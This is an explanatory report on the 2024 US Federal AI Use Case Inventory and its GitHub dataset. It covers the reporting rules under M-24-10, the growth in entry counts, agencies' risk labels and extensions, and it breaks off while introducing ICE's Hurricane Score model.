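# The 2024 US Federal AI Use Case Inventory and Its GitHub Dataset

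## What agencies had to report in 2024 and how the data were published

The 2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory is a public list of how US government agencies use or plan to use artificial intelligence (AI). The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that instructs agencies on this reporting, combined the agencies' answers into one spreadsheet and published it in December 2024 on GitHub, a website for sharing code and data. Each entry describes one AI use case, meaning a specific situation in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI for its work. *AI in Action*, a post Clare Martorana (2025) wrote as Federal Chief Information Officer, gives examples such as an assistant that answers procurement questions at the Department of Labor and software that helps patent examiners find relevant documents. The first version had 1,757 entries from 37 agencies, and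 an update in January 2025 brought the total to 2,133 entries from 41 agencies.

Agencies had published inventories before, but in 2024 OMB gave them a much longer questionnaire. For the first time, it covered whether a use could affect people's rights or safety and what the agency had done about the risk.

### The legal basis

President Trump created the inventory requirement on 3 December 2020 by signing Executive Order 13960. Section 5 of the order (Federal Register, 2020) required each agency to list its non-classified and non-sensitive uses of AI every year, share the list with other agencies and make it public as far as the law allowed. The Chief Information Officers Council (CIO Council), a body of the agencies' senior technology officials, set the format. The order did not cover the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, independent regulators, research and development, or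 AI inside "common commercial products, such as word processors or map navigation systems".

The *Advancing American Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) made the inventory a statutory requirement for five years, so the requirement expires around the start of 2028 unless Congress renews it. Congress also encouraged OMB to set up a single online directory of uses across agencies, which is roughly what the GitHub file became. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, published on 1 November 2023 (Federal Register, 2023), then made OMB responsible for the inventory instructions and extended them to cover how agencies manage AI's risks.

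OMB's director, Shalanda Young, set the rules on AI risk in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a memorandum dated 28 March 2024 and known by its number, M-24-10. It created two categories of AI use, which Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) summarize in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, a comparison of three years of inventories. A use is rights-impacting if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or access to critical services. It is safety-impacting if the decisions affect human safety, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

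For both categories, M-24-10 required minimum risk management practices, including an impact assessment, real-world testing and an independent evaluation. Agencies had to have these in place by 1 December 2024 or stop using the AI, according to the CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024). OMB could grant a non-renewable extension of up to one year. An agency's chief AI officer could also waive a particular practice for a particular use, after a written assessment showing that the practice would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations.

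OMB issued the detailed instructions on 14 August 2024 in *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024). According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, and OMB replaced memorandum M-24-10 with M-25-21 that April. OMB kept the annual inventory in the new memorandum.

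### What counted as AI and as a use

OMB used the definition of AI in the fiscal year 2019 defense authorization act, which covers five overlapping categories: systems that perform tasks in unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight, or that learn from data; systems that solve tasks requiring human-like perception, planning, learning or communication; systems designed to think or act like a human; techniques, including machine learning, that approximate a cognitive task; and systems designed to act rationally, such as software agents and robots.

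This definition could cover a lot of ordinary software if read literally, so OMB repeated some clarifications from M-24-10. All forms of machine learning count as AI, including generative AI. Systems whose behavior is defined only by human-written rules do not count, and these include robotic process automation, which is software that carries out a fixed series of clicks and keystrokes. Agencies cannot leave out a system because it is technically simple, and human supervision does not affect whether a system counts. For example, the inventory should include a small statistical model fitted to past benefit claims but not a much larger program of hand-written eligibility rules.

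Each entry in the inventory covers one use of AI, so one piece of software can have several entries. Das and colleagues note that PATTERN, a Justice Department tool that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, had two entries in 2024. The guidance has no rule on how finely agencies should divide the uses of one system, so the number of AI systems in government cannot be worked out from the total number of entries.

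Agencies had to list planned uses as well as new and existing ones. A use counted as "planned" once the agency had allocated money or other resources to it or approved a formal plan to develop or buy it. Agencies had to keep listing uses from earlier inventories that had since ended, marked as no longer in use, but could delete entries that no longer met the criteria. AI embedded in another application counted the same as standalone AI, regardless of who had built it. An agency unsure about a use was to "err on the side of inclusion".

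OMB exempted most research and development. Agencies still had to report a research project if they were already using it to control or significantly influence a decision about individuals, or if there was an approved agreement to move it into operation. Officials at the Department of Energy and NASA told GAO that a clearer definition of research had reduced their use case totals between 2023 and 2024. National security systems and the intelligence community were exempt altogether. The 2024 file includes independent regulators that the 2020 order had left out, such as the Federal Reserve Board and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

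The Defense Department had to report only aggregate figures about its uses. Other agencies could do the same for a use if releasing its details would conflict with the law, for instance under the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. To limit this exception, OMB required agencies to justify each use they reported this way. They could not withhold details because the public never dealt with the system, or to hide inefficiency or error or avoid embarrassment. If only some details were sensitive, the agency was to withhold those and publish the rest.

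### The five stages of development

Agencies had to assign each entry one of five stages, for which GAO gives the definitions in the supplemental instructions. "Initiated" means the agency has expressed a need and documented the purpose and high-level requirements. "Acquisition or development" means the agency has chosen the use for development or is already developing it, with the necessary tools and data infrastructure available. "Implementation and assessment" means the system is undergoing functionality and security testing. "Operation and maintenance" means the AI is part of the agency's operations and the agency monitors its performance. "Retired" means the agency has ended the use or is ending it.

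The first of these definitions requires only a documented need, a lower standard than that of the main guidance, under which a planned use must have resources or an approved plan. The stages also matter to anyone using the inventory to measure how much AI is in service. Of the 282 generative AI entries that GAO identified at 11 agencies, 84 were at the initiated stage and 75 were in acquisition or development, so more than half had not yet reached testing.

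### Three tiers of questions and 62 columns

Agencies had to report more about some AI uses than others, depending on how they classified them. In an appendix to its guidance, OMB listed 12 basic items for every entry, including the use's purpose, outputs, stage and risk category. Another 22 items, about topics such as contracts, data, code and computing, applied only to entries at certain stages. The remaining 13 items applied only to entries the agency had marked as rights-impacting or safety-impacting.

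These 47 items became 62 columns in the public file, mostly because follow-up questions and "other, please explain" answers have their own columns. The 2023 file had ten columns, and OMB cut the number from 62 to 36 for 2025. The grouping below follows the full list of columns that Das and colleagues compiled.

| Columns | Subject | What agencies had to state |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Name and owner | Name of the use, agency, abbreviation, bureau |
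| 5–9 | Purpose | Topic area, whether the use is a common commercial one, intended purpose and benefits, outputs |
| 10–11 | Classification | Stage of development; rights-impacting, safety-impacting, both or neither |
| 12–15 | Dates | When the use began, entered development, went into service and ended |
| 16–17 | Contracts | Whether the agency or a contractor developed the system, and the contract numbers |
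| 18–22 | Public services | Whether the use supports a major public-facing service or gives information to the public |
| 23–30 | Data and privacy | Personal information, privacy review, training data and its documentation, demographic variables in the model |
| 31–35 | Code and security | Custom code, access to it, link to any open source code, security authorization |
| 36–44 | Computing resources | Waiting time for developer tools, access to computing power, reuse of existing tools, internal review |
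| 45–62 | Risk practices | Extensions, assessments, testing, monitoring, notice, appeals and opt-outs |

The contract columns are among the more useful additions because outsiders can look up a contract number in other federal records. Martorana wrote that the aim was to make procurement and development more transparent. The computing columns record the obstacles that an agency's own developers faced, including how long they had waited for basic tools.

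Columns 45 to 62 first cover whether the agency had requested an extension, then the impact assessment, real-world testing, the key risks and how the agency identified them, independent evaluation, and monitoring after deployment. Agencies also had to state whether the AI could act without direct human involvement in a way that significantly affects rights or safety. The remaining questions cover whether the people affected get notice of the AI, whether the agency has consulted them and looked for differences in performance between demographic groups, and whether a person can contest the outcome or choose a human alternative.

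An agency that marked a use as neither rights-impacting nor safety-impacting did not have to answer any of these questions. M-24-10 limited agencies' discretion by presuming that certain categories of use were rights-impacting or safety-impacting. An agency could leave the label off a use in one of those categories only if its chief AI officer made a formal determination that the label did not apply. By 1 December 2024, the officer also had to recertify the active determinations, report them to OMB and publish the list.

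Although the 2024 questionnaire was generally longer, OMB no longer asked agencies to name the techniques behind each use, as they had done in their own words in 2023. No column separates generative AI from other kinds, such as image recognition, so GAO had to confirm with the agencies which entries were generative.

A blank cell can mean that the question did not apply or that the agency skipped it, and a reader has to work out which from the entry's other answers. This is not always possible. For example, NASA gave the stage of its navigation software for the Perseverance Mars rover as "In production", which is not one of the five options, so Das and colleagues could not determine whether NASA had to answer the question about personal information.

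### The question about common commercial products

Column 7 grew out of a dispute about the 2020 order's exclusion of "common commercial products". A law enforcement subcommittee of the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises the president, published its objections in *Expand the AI Use Case Inventory* in February 2024. The subcommittee saw little reason to make agencies disclose their use of ordinary office software. But nobody had defined the excluded products beyond the order's two examples, and facial recognition software and license plate readers are also on general sale. The subcommittee wanted OMB or the CIO Council to narrow the exclusion so that it would not apply to law enforcement uses that affect rights or safety. It argued that the exclusion should depend on the purpose of the use rather than the commercial availability of the tool.

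OMB's August 2024 guidance replaced the exclusion with a question about whether a use relied solely on off-the-shelf or freely available AI products. In the public file, the question is whether the use appears on a list of general commercial products and services. Das and colleagues count 19 tasks on that list, such as summarizing a long report or searching for information. A list of tasks is fairly close to the test of purpose that the subcommittee had proposed.

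Agencies still had to list a use that relied solely on a listed product, but they could skip the questions about computing resources and, for systems in operation, the one about personal information. The Commerce Department left column 7 blank for its use of GitHub Copilot, a commercial coding assistant, so it is unclear whether those questions applied. For the following year, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) moved widely used commercial AI out of the individual entries and into a consolidated report.

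### From the agencies to GitHub

Agencies had until 15 October 2024 to request extensions and until 16 December to submit their inventories. They filled in an online form for each use, then posted all releasable entries on their own websites as a CSV file, a plain-text table. An agency without any AI had to tell OMB and post a notice that it had none. The combined file on GitHub therefore repeats material that agencies had to publish separately.

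The repository's front page, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024), lists two folders. One holds the 2024 inventory in CSV and Excel (XLS) formats and the 2023 inventory in Excel. The other holds the data dictionary, a structured text file that defines each column, its permitted answers and the conditions under which an agency had to fill it in. OMB labeled the inventory files "raw", and they do contain irregular answers, such as NASA's.

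OMB also said it would process updates "on a rolling basis". The January version of the page, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025), gives new totals but the same file names, and OMB published no numbered releases. So anyone who cites a figure from the dataset also needs to give the file's date.

The most consequential gap in the combined file is its lack of use case identifiers. Agencies had to give OMB an identifier for each use, but the guidance allowed them to remove it from their public inventories. Without identifiers, nobody can reliably follow a use from one year to the next, because agencies rename, merge and split their entries. The National Archives, for example, listed a search tool in 2024 and added "(aka ArchiAI)" to its name a year later. Das and colleagues had to link entries by comparing titles, descriptions and bureaus, and reviewed the doubtful pairs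 by hand. The gap also weakens the rule that retired uses must stay on the list, because when a title from 2023 is missing in 2024, the agency may have dropped the entry or only renamed it.

At least two outside organizations keep copies. The ACLU of Massachusetts, a civil liberties group, has the front page as it stood on 17 December 2024, with the totals that OMB later replaced. The Data Rescue Project, which preserves government data, downloaded the repository on 21 February 2025, after the January update. Its copy, *Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2025), includes the spreadsheets and the data dictionary.

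## The counts in December 2024 and January 2025, and why they rose

OMB's combined list for 2023 had 710 entries. The 2024 inventory had 1,757 in December, an increase of 147%, and 2,133 in January, triple the 2023 total. Agencies adopted more AI over that year, but much of the increase came from agencies that had previously reported little or nothing.

### Four late agencies

OMB's front page of 23 January 2025 lists four agencies that it had not yet included on 17 December 2024, the day after the submission deadline: the Department of Justice with 240 entries, Transportation with 66, Education with 54 and the National Credit Union Administration, which regulates credit unions, with 16. These 376 entries account for the whole difference between the two totals, as the combined count for the other 37 agencies did not change. The December count is therefore best treated as an incomplete version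 of the January count.

Later growth figures depend heavily on which of the two counts is used. Agencies reported 3,611 uses in 2025. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) and Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) compared this with the December count and reported an increase of 105%. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) used the January count and reported an increase of 69%. The lower figure is better because the 105% figure includes all 314 of Justice's 2025 entries as new uses.

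Some writers have also mixed figures from the two versions. In March 2025, 17 organizations urged OMB to keep the inventory at its existing level of detail. Their letter, the Federation of American Scientists' *A Call to Uphold OMB Guidance on Federal Agency Use Case Inventories* (2025), cites "more than 1,700" uses and a "200% increase" over the previous year. The total is from December, when the increase was 147%, but the 200% increase fits only the January total.

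### Agencies and topics

Ten agencies account for 72% of the entries in the January file.

| Agency | Entries | Share of all entries |
|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | 271 | 12.7% |
| Justice | 240 | 11.3% |
| Veterans Affairs | 229 | 10.7% |
| Homeland Security | 183 | 8.6% |
| Interior | 180 | 8.4% |
| Agency for International Development | 137 | 6.4% |
| Agriculture | 89 | 4.2% |
| Energy | 79 | 3.7% |
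| Labor | 70 | 3.3% |
| Transportation | 66 | 3.1% |

Sixteen of the 41 agencies reported fewer than ten uses each, for a total of 69. The Postal Regulatory Commission reported one.

Brookings found that large agencies, those with more than 15,000 employees, held 69% of the 2024 entries. Large agencies averaged 114 entries each, midsize agencies 32, and agencies with fewer than 1,000 employees four. In 2025 the large agencies' share rose to 76%. Brookings suggests that large agencies are expanding their use of AI faster, partly because they have more staff and money for experiments and partly because their missions differ. But some of the 2025 rise in share came from a change in what NASA, a large agency, chose to report.

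The published breakdown by topic comes from the December data. Martorana put about 46% of uses in the "mission-enabling" category, which covers internal work such as finance, personnel, buildings, procurement and cybersecurity. Health and medical uses made up about 13%, and government services, including benefits, about 9%. The list includes software that speeds up investigations of food poisoning outbreaks at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and a tool that looks for fraudulent changes to the bank details on veterans' benefit payments. The December data probably understate law enforcement's share because Justice was not yet in the file. Law enforcement made up 54% of Justice's entries in 2025, according to Brookings.

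Martorana also wrote that agencies had developed about half of the reported uses in-house. Das and colleagues found a lower share in the January file. Among the entries required to answer the question, 31.8% were developed in-house, 35.3% by contractors and 11.7% by both, while about a fifth were left blank. Percentages from this dataset often depend on how the analyst treats blanks. The two accounts are compatible if Martorana ignored the blanks and counted the combined projects as in-house, which would make the in-house share about 55%.

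### How many uses were in service

The Department of Health and Human Services had the longest list, with 271 entries. *Three Quick Points about the 2024 HHS AI Use Case Inventory*, a post by ASTP, the department's technology policy office, breaks them down by stage: 59 were initiated, 57 were in acquisition or development, 35 were in implementation and assessment, 104 were in operation and maintenance, and 16 were retired. Only 38% were therefore in regular operation, and 43% had not yet reached testing.

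Das and colleagues give similar figures for a larger part of the file, the 1,332 entries from 2024 that they could match to an entry in 2025. In 2024, 584 of these (44%) were in operation, 171 were in testing and 543 were at an earlier stage. The matched entries may not be typical of the whole file. If the share in operation was between the health department's 38% and this 44%, roughly 800 to 950 of the 2,133 entries described AI in regular use.

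Earlier lists contained an even smaller share of working systems. GAO's *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023), an audit of 23 large civilian agencies, counted about 1,200 current and planned uses for fiscal year 2022. Agencies said they were using the AI in only about 200 of these.

### GAO's comparison of 2023 and 2024

For its July 2025 audit, GAO selected 12 agencies that had publicly reported generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content on request). It examined the inventories of 11, leaving out the Defense Department because of its exemption. GAO staff used the names and summaries in OMB's 2023 and 2024 files to pick out every entry that might involve generative AI, then asked the agencies to check the results. Veterans Affairs did not reply in time, so its number is GAO's estimate.

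At these agencies, total entries rose 94%, from 571 to 1,110. Generative AI entries rose about ninefold, from 32 to 282. Four of the agencies had reported no generative AI in 2023, and in 2024 only NASA reported none. Internal support accounted for 61% of the generative entries, a higher share than in the whole inventory. Government services accounted for 15% and health for 9%.

Because GAO chose agencies that had reported generative AI, the ninefold increase may not hold for the rest of the government. GAO also found duplicate entries and empty fields in the data. It judged the data good enough for a general overview of how many uses agencies reported, but did not vouch for the data's complete accuracy.

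GAO's total of 1,110 equals the sum of those 11 agencies' entries on OMB's January page, so subtracting GAO's figures from the government-wide totals gives the counts for all other agencies. The 2023 figure for Justice in the table below is implied by the department's own growth rate.

| Group | 2023 | 2024 | Share of the total rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO's 11 agencies, generative AI | 32 | 282 | 18% |
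| GAO's 11 agencies, other AI | 539 | 828 | 20% |
| Justice | 15 | 240 | 16% |
| All other agencies | 124 | 783 | 46% |
| Total | 710 | 2,133 | 100% |

More than 60% of the rise thus came from agencies outside GAO's group. Those agencies together had only 139 entries in 2023, and many of them were new to the inventory. Brookings counts 21 agencies in the 2023 file, none of them small, and 41 in the 2024 file. The Federal Reserve Board, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which did not have to report under the 2020 order, together had 133 entries in 2024. Banking and securities regulators may well have been using machine learning for years before 2024.

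### Real growth and wider reporting

Martorana wrote that agencies had "more than doubled their AI use in the last year". FedScoop's *Federal government discloses more than 1,700 AI use cases*, a news report on the December release, said only that agencies had more than doubled the number of uses they reported. The inventory supports FedScoop's claim. Whether it also supports Martorana's depends on how much of the increase was new AI rather than existing or planned AI that agencies had not listed before.

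Justice is the clearest case of wider reporting. According to the Department of Justice's *AI Inventory* page, the 2024 list had 241 entries, "a 1507% increase from 2023", which implies 15 entries the year before. OMB lists 240, as does another Department of Justice document that repeats the 1507% figure. The department had asked all 42 of its components for their uses, and all of them answered. It is unlikely that Justice had only 15 uses in 2023 and began another 225 within a year. Growth was slower in the next inventory. MeriTalk's *DOJ says AI use cases grew nearly 31% in 2025* gives a total of 315, of which 188 were active.

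Agencies also differed in what they counted as one use. Justice made a single entry for a commercial tool if several components used it only for the same purpose, and combined its many litigation tools. Veterans Affairs made separate entries for two lines of ultrasound scanner, the Vivid iq and the Vivid E80/E90/E95. The two departments' totals therefore show little about which relies more on AI.

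Changes to the research exclusion both raised and lowered the counts. The Department of Energy listed 45 use cases in 2022 and about 180 in 2023. FedScoop's *Increase in Energy’s reported AI uses reflects ‘enhanced’ guidance from White House* quotes a department spokesperson who attributed the increase to clearer rules on what counted as a use case and what counted as research. Few if any of the 2022 entries remained on the 2023 list, which included a groundwater modeling use case that had been in use since 2003. Energy's count fell to 79 after OMB clarified the exclusion again in 2024, then rose to 340 in 2025.

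NASA's numbers varied even more. It was one of the two agencies with the most uses in fiscal year 2022, but it listed only 18 in 2024 and then 425 in 2025. Its officials attributed the fall to the same clarification. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that there had been no major change in the agency's strategy or actual use, and that the 2025 list included research it had previously left out (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). The government-wide increase in 2025 was 69%, or 51% without NASA and 40% without NASA and Energy.

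The rules also lowered the 2024 counts for Energy and NASA, so GAO's 94% figure may understate growth at the agencies it studied. If Energy had about 180 entries in the 2023 file, the number of entries from the other ten agencies grew by roughly 160%, although some of that growth could again reflect better reporting.

Errors and gaps in the earlier inventories make any comparison with them less certain. In its 2023 audit, GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 inventories it examined. Some lacked required information, such as the stage of development, and two included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI. GAO recommended that all 15 agencies correct their inventories. Its 2025 audit covered nine of these agencies, and none of the nine had fully carried out the recommendation by July 2025.

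The totals also fell from about 1,200 for fiscal year 2022 to 710 in 2023, while generative AI was becoming widely available. The two totals are not strictly comparable, since GAO's 2022 figure may include uses that agencies never made public. Still, a fall that large is hard to explain by a decline in use, and it suggests that the 2023 count was a low starting point for measuring growth.

The rise in generative AI that GAO identified is the best evidence of real growth. The public has had easy access to these tools only since late 2022, so agencies are unlikely to have had a large backlog of unlisted older uses. A change in reporting rules also would not easily explain why generative AI uses rose ninefold while other AI uses at the same agencies rose by only 54%. The health department's earlier list was already fairly full, so its 66% increase, from 163 entries to 271, also suggests real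 growth, though less strongly. But more than half of the generative entries had not yet reached testing, so the growth included plans as well as working systems.

Brookings concludes that the growth since the inventories began reflects both clearer guidance and real expansion. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop about the 2025 increase, "It's probably both and also NASA." The same seems true of 2024, with Justice in NASA's place. Martorana's claim could be true, but the inventory cannot confirm it, because that would require the number of systems in operation in both years, and in 2023 agencies described the stage of each use in their own words. The 2024 file records when each use went into service, where agencies filled in the date. If more than 15 of Justice's entries were in service before the 2023 inventory, for example, at least some of them must have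 been old uses that the department was reporting for the first time.

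## What agencies reported about uses that affect rights or safety

In the January 2025 file, agencies labeled 351 of the 2,133 entries (16%) as rights-impacting, safety-impacting or both. They had to answer questions about risk only for these entries. Agencies chose the labels themselves, so the total depends on how each agency interpreted the rules in M-24-10 as well as on what AI it used.

### The definitions and the list of presumed uses

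Both definitions in M-24-10 depend on whether the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision. For rights-impacting AI, the decision must also concern a specific person or organization and have a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on them. The rights covered include privacy and equal opportunities in areas such as housing, credit and employment.

A safety-impacting decision does not have to concern a specific person. AI is also safety-impacting if its output directly produces an action that could significantly affect safety.

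An appendix to M-24-10 lists 14 purposes for which OMB presumed AI to be safety-impacting, such as controlling electrical grids. It also lists 14 for which OMB presumed AI to be rights-impacting, such as identifying criminal suspects or detecting benefit fraud. Medical devices, diagnosis and treatment are on both lists. The presumption applied if an agency used the AI, or expected to use it, to "control or significantly influence" the outcome of a listed activity.

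This standard is easier to meet than the one in the definition, because AI can significantly influence a decision without being a principal basis for it. Software that sets the order in which staff examine benefit claims might be an example. The lists were not exhaustive, so a use that met the definition needed the safeguards even if its purpose was on neither list.

### How a chief AI officer could overrule the presumption

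A chief AI officer could determine that a listed use did not meet the definition, but only on the basis of a documented risk assessment of that system and its context. The officer could not delegate the decision and had to send OMB the justification and evidence within 30 days. One determination could cover a group of closely related systems if their risks were substantially identical. After a determination, the agency did not have to apply any of the safeguards to the use or answer the risk questions about it. A waiver removed only particular safeguards, and the use kept its label.

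The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) gave an unusually detailed account of these decisions. Hysen (2024), in *AI at DHS*, wrote as the department's chief AI officer that he had overruled the presumption for 27 uses and that 39 uses were rights-impacting or safety-impacting. Without his determinations, the department would have had 66 such uses. (OMB's file shows 34 for the department, and neither source explains the difference.)

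One of the 27 was the AI that surveillance towers along the border use to distinguish people from similarly shaped objects. Tracking people's location for law enforcement is on the rights list. But border agents review every alert before acting, so Hysen concluded that the AI was not a principal basis for a decision affecting rights. He wrote that he would have decided differently if the AI predicted whether a person belonged to a smuggling group, or if its alerts sent out agents automatically. He still told the border agency to apply the safeguards by February 2025 because of public interest in the towers.

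Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* (2025) argues that the department read the definition too narrowly, because "a principal basis" need only be an important factor in a decision, and the towers exist to start a process that can end in detention. The article also notes that people tend to defer to automated outputs, which makes human review a weaker safeguard than it seems.

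Hysen labeled Hurricane Score, a model that scores individual immigrants, as rights-impacting even though officers make the decisions and consider many other factors. Treating it differently from the towers is defensible because the score assesses a specific person, while the towers only detect that someone is there. The department's treatment of translation tools is harder to explain. It labeled CBP Translate, which border officers use only for informal conversations, but not a real-time translation tool that the immigration enforcement agency was developing. Just Security expected agents to use the second tool to explain people's rights and deadlines to them.

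### Differences between agencies

In the December file, agencies labeled 227 uses, about 13% of the total, as affecting rights or safety. The January update added 124 more, all from the Department of Justice; the other three late agencies reported none. Veterans Affairs and Justice together account for 77% of the uses labeled as of January, and 25 of the 41 agencies labeled none. The table uses OMB's January figures.

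| Agency | Entries | Rights- or safety-impacting | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 229 | 145 | 63% |
| Justice | 240 | 124 | 52% |
| Social Security Administration | 23 | 9 | 39% |
| Homeland Security | 183 | 34 | 19% |
| Agency for International Development | 137 | 17 | 12% |
| Agriculture | 89 | 4 | 4% |
| Health and Human Services | 271 | 4 | 1% |
| Interior | 180 | 0 | 0% |
| Other 33 agencies | 781 | 14 | 2% |
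| Total | 2,133 | 351 | 16% |

Some of these differences reflect what the agencies do. Veterans Affairs runs a large hospital system, and most of its labeled uses are medical. A spokesperson told Nextgov that many are devices that the Food and Drug Administration has cleared (*VA accounts for majority of all agencies’ safety- and rights-impacting AI*, 2025). Justice does much of the law enforcement work on the rights list. Health and Human Services mainly funds, regulates and studies healthcare, and Interior does a lot of scientific work and land management.

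Different labeling practices probably matter too. Veterans Affairs had written an internal document that classified a representative set of possible uses and gave the reasons, which may have led its staff to apply the labels more often. M-24-10 also covered planned uses, so an early stage of development does not by itself explain the health department's low share. Interior's zero is surprising because the department operates dams and employs police officers, and both kinds of work are on OMB's lists. Interior may have had no such uses, its chief AI officer may have overruled the presumption, or staff may have missed some. The agency's published determinations would help distinguish these cases, but the combined file has no column for them.

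In *Exploring the 2024 Federal AI Inventories* (2025), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, reported that the inventories had improved but still had inconsistencies. Das and colleagues cite the review as evidence of inconsistent and blank risk labels. Blank labels seem to be the smaller problem, since only 15 of the 1,332 entries from 2024 that Das and colleagues matched to 2025 had a blank or irregular label. Agencies had marked 102 of these entries as rights-impacting, 17 as safety-impacting and 153 as both.

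### What agencies had to answer about risk

The risk questions largely follow the safeguards in M-24-10. Some of these safeguards applied only to rights-impacting AI, but OMB asked agencies the questions about both rights-impacting and safety-impacting uses. So a "no" to the question about appeals is not a violation if the use is only safety-impacting.

| Question | What M-24-10 required | Applied to |
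|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Document the purpose, benefits, risks and data quality; do not use the AI if the benefits do not meaningfully outweigh the risks | Both |
| Real-world testing | Test in conditions as close as possible to actual use | Both |
| Key risks | Identify who could be affected and how the system could fail | Both |
| Independent evaluation | Have officials not directly involved in development review the assessment and test results | Both |
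| Monitoring | Watch for worse performance and new risks; review and retest at least once a year | Both |
| Action without human involvement | Identify the decisions that need additional human oversight | Both |
| Notice | Tell people who are likely to be affected when they use a service that relies on AI | Both |
| Disparities | Look for significant differences in performance between demographic groups and mitigate harmful ones | Rights |
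| Consultation | Seek feedback from affected communities and the public | Rights |
| Appeal | Let people contest the outcome before a human, where practicable | Rights |
| Opt-out | Offer a human alternative, where practicable | Rights |

An "independent" evaluation could be entirely internal, carried out by the chief AI officer, an agency oversight board or an existing testing office. The opt-out rule did not apply to AI used solely to investigate fraud, cybersecurity incidents or crimes, and a chief AI officer could waive it if a human alternative would be less fair or cause the agency undue hardship.

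Agencies often had limited information about the systems they were assessing. Gizmodo's *Federal Agencies Lack Critical Information About Some of Their Riskiest AI Systems* examined the 227 labeled uses in the December file. Agencies had no access to the source code for at least 105 of them and left that question blank for another 60. They had no documentation of the training and evaluation data for at least 25 and left that question blank for 51. Veterans Affairs was acquiring a model to predict chronic diseases but reported that it was unclear how the company had obtained the medical records used to train the model.

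This did not necessarily break the rules. M-24-10 let an agency without access to the data rely on a sufficiently detailed description from the vendor, and let an agency without the code test a system by observing its outputs. But an agency could answer "yes" to the question about impact assessments after either examining the model closely or reviewing the vendor's paperwork.

The free-text answers about key risks vary widely in detail. Just Security found that Customs and Border Protection gave the same answer for every labeled use without an extension, saying that it had identified and mitigated the risks but that the details "may be law enforcement sensitive". These uses made up a third of the department's labeled uses in service. The answer for ARGOS, which helps analysts assess whether companies are misusing the government's employment eligibility checks, was more informative. It listed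 weaknesses such as uneven accuracy across industries and failure to recognize sarcasm, though it described the remedies in terms too technical for most outsiders. Vague answers matter because, under M-24-10, the inventory entry served as the public notice of the AI.

Agencies answered "no" more than 60% of the time when asked whether the AI could act without direct human involvement, according to Das and colleagues. These answers rule out fully automated decisions in those cases, but they do not show how often staff depart from the AI's recommendation.

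### Extensions and reported compliance

CIO Council's *2024 AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) reports that 206 rights-impacting or safety-impacting uses in the December data received an extension. Agencies most often asked for more time to do independent evaluations, mitigate emerging risks and complete impact assessments. But Martorana wrote that, as of 16 December 2024, agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of such uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%. Nearly half of the rights-impacting uses had a way to appeal, opt out or both.

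Both statements can be true, because an agency that met all but one of the requirements still needed an extension. Martorana's percentages imply that at most 45 of the 227 uses lacked an impact assessment and at most 68 lacked an independent evaluation. Even if all 206 extensions had gone to uses on that list, at least 161 of the extended uses would already have had an impact assessment. Agencies may also have finished some of the missing work after requesting extensions, because the requests were due two months before the inventories.

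At least eight of the 206 uses that received extensions were not among the 227 on the list. Only five DHS uses received extensions, so at least 29 of the department's 34 uses in OMB's file had none. That leaves at most 198 uses on the list that could have had one. The CIO Council gave the two totals separately and did not say that the 206 were among the 227. Vota (2026), in *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, divided 206 by 227 and called the result a "91 percent non-compliance rate", which treats all 206 as part of the 227.

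The remaining extensions may have gone to Justice, which was not yet in the file, or to uses that agencies had withheld from the public. If all 206 extensions belonged to uses in the January file, they would cover 59% of the 351. At least 153 would then have gone to Veterans Affairs and Justice, because the other agencies had too few labeled uses to account for more than 53.

M-24-10 allowed extensions, and an extended use might have lacked one safeguard or nearly all of them, so neither percentage is a failure rate. Some labeled uses were also still in development, so nobody was yet subject to their decisions. But for each extension, OMB had accepted that the agency could not meet every requirement on time, after reviewing how the agency planned to reduce the risks and what disruption shutting down the AI might cause. People could therefore be subject to an AI system for up to another year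 before all the safeguards were in place.

At DHS, 24 of the 29 uses in service labeled as affecting rights or safety met all the requirements by December, according to Hysen. The other five received extensions. They were CBP Translate, two tools for searching social media, a body scanner and a tool that extracts faces from video evidence. Hysen wrote that the department needed more information from vendors, including details about training data and accuracy. Just Security criticized the inventory entries themselves for not explaining why the department needed more time or why each tool was too important to switch off.

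Hysen issued no waivers for AI uses in operation. The combined file has no separate column for waivers, so readers can look for them in the summary that each agency had to publish.

Martorana's percentages are also based on the agencies' own answers and predate the Justice Department's entries, which make up 35% of the labeled uses in January. The completion rates for the full file could therefore be lower, since Justice left the impact assessment question blank for at least one of those uses, the records search service LexisNexis Accurint. The file's extension column would allow a closer check, although it records only whether an agency requested an extension, not whether OMB granted it.

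### One entry in detail: Hurricane Score

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of DHS, used the Hurricane Score model (DHS-2408) to estimate how likely people in a monitoring program, an alternative to detention, were to abscond. ICE began using it in February 2019, nearly six years before the first inventory with risk questions.

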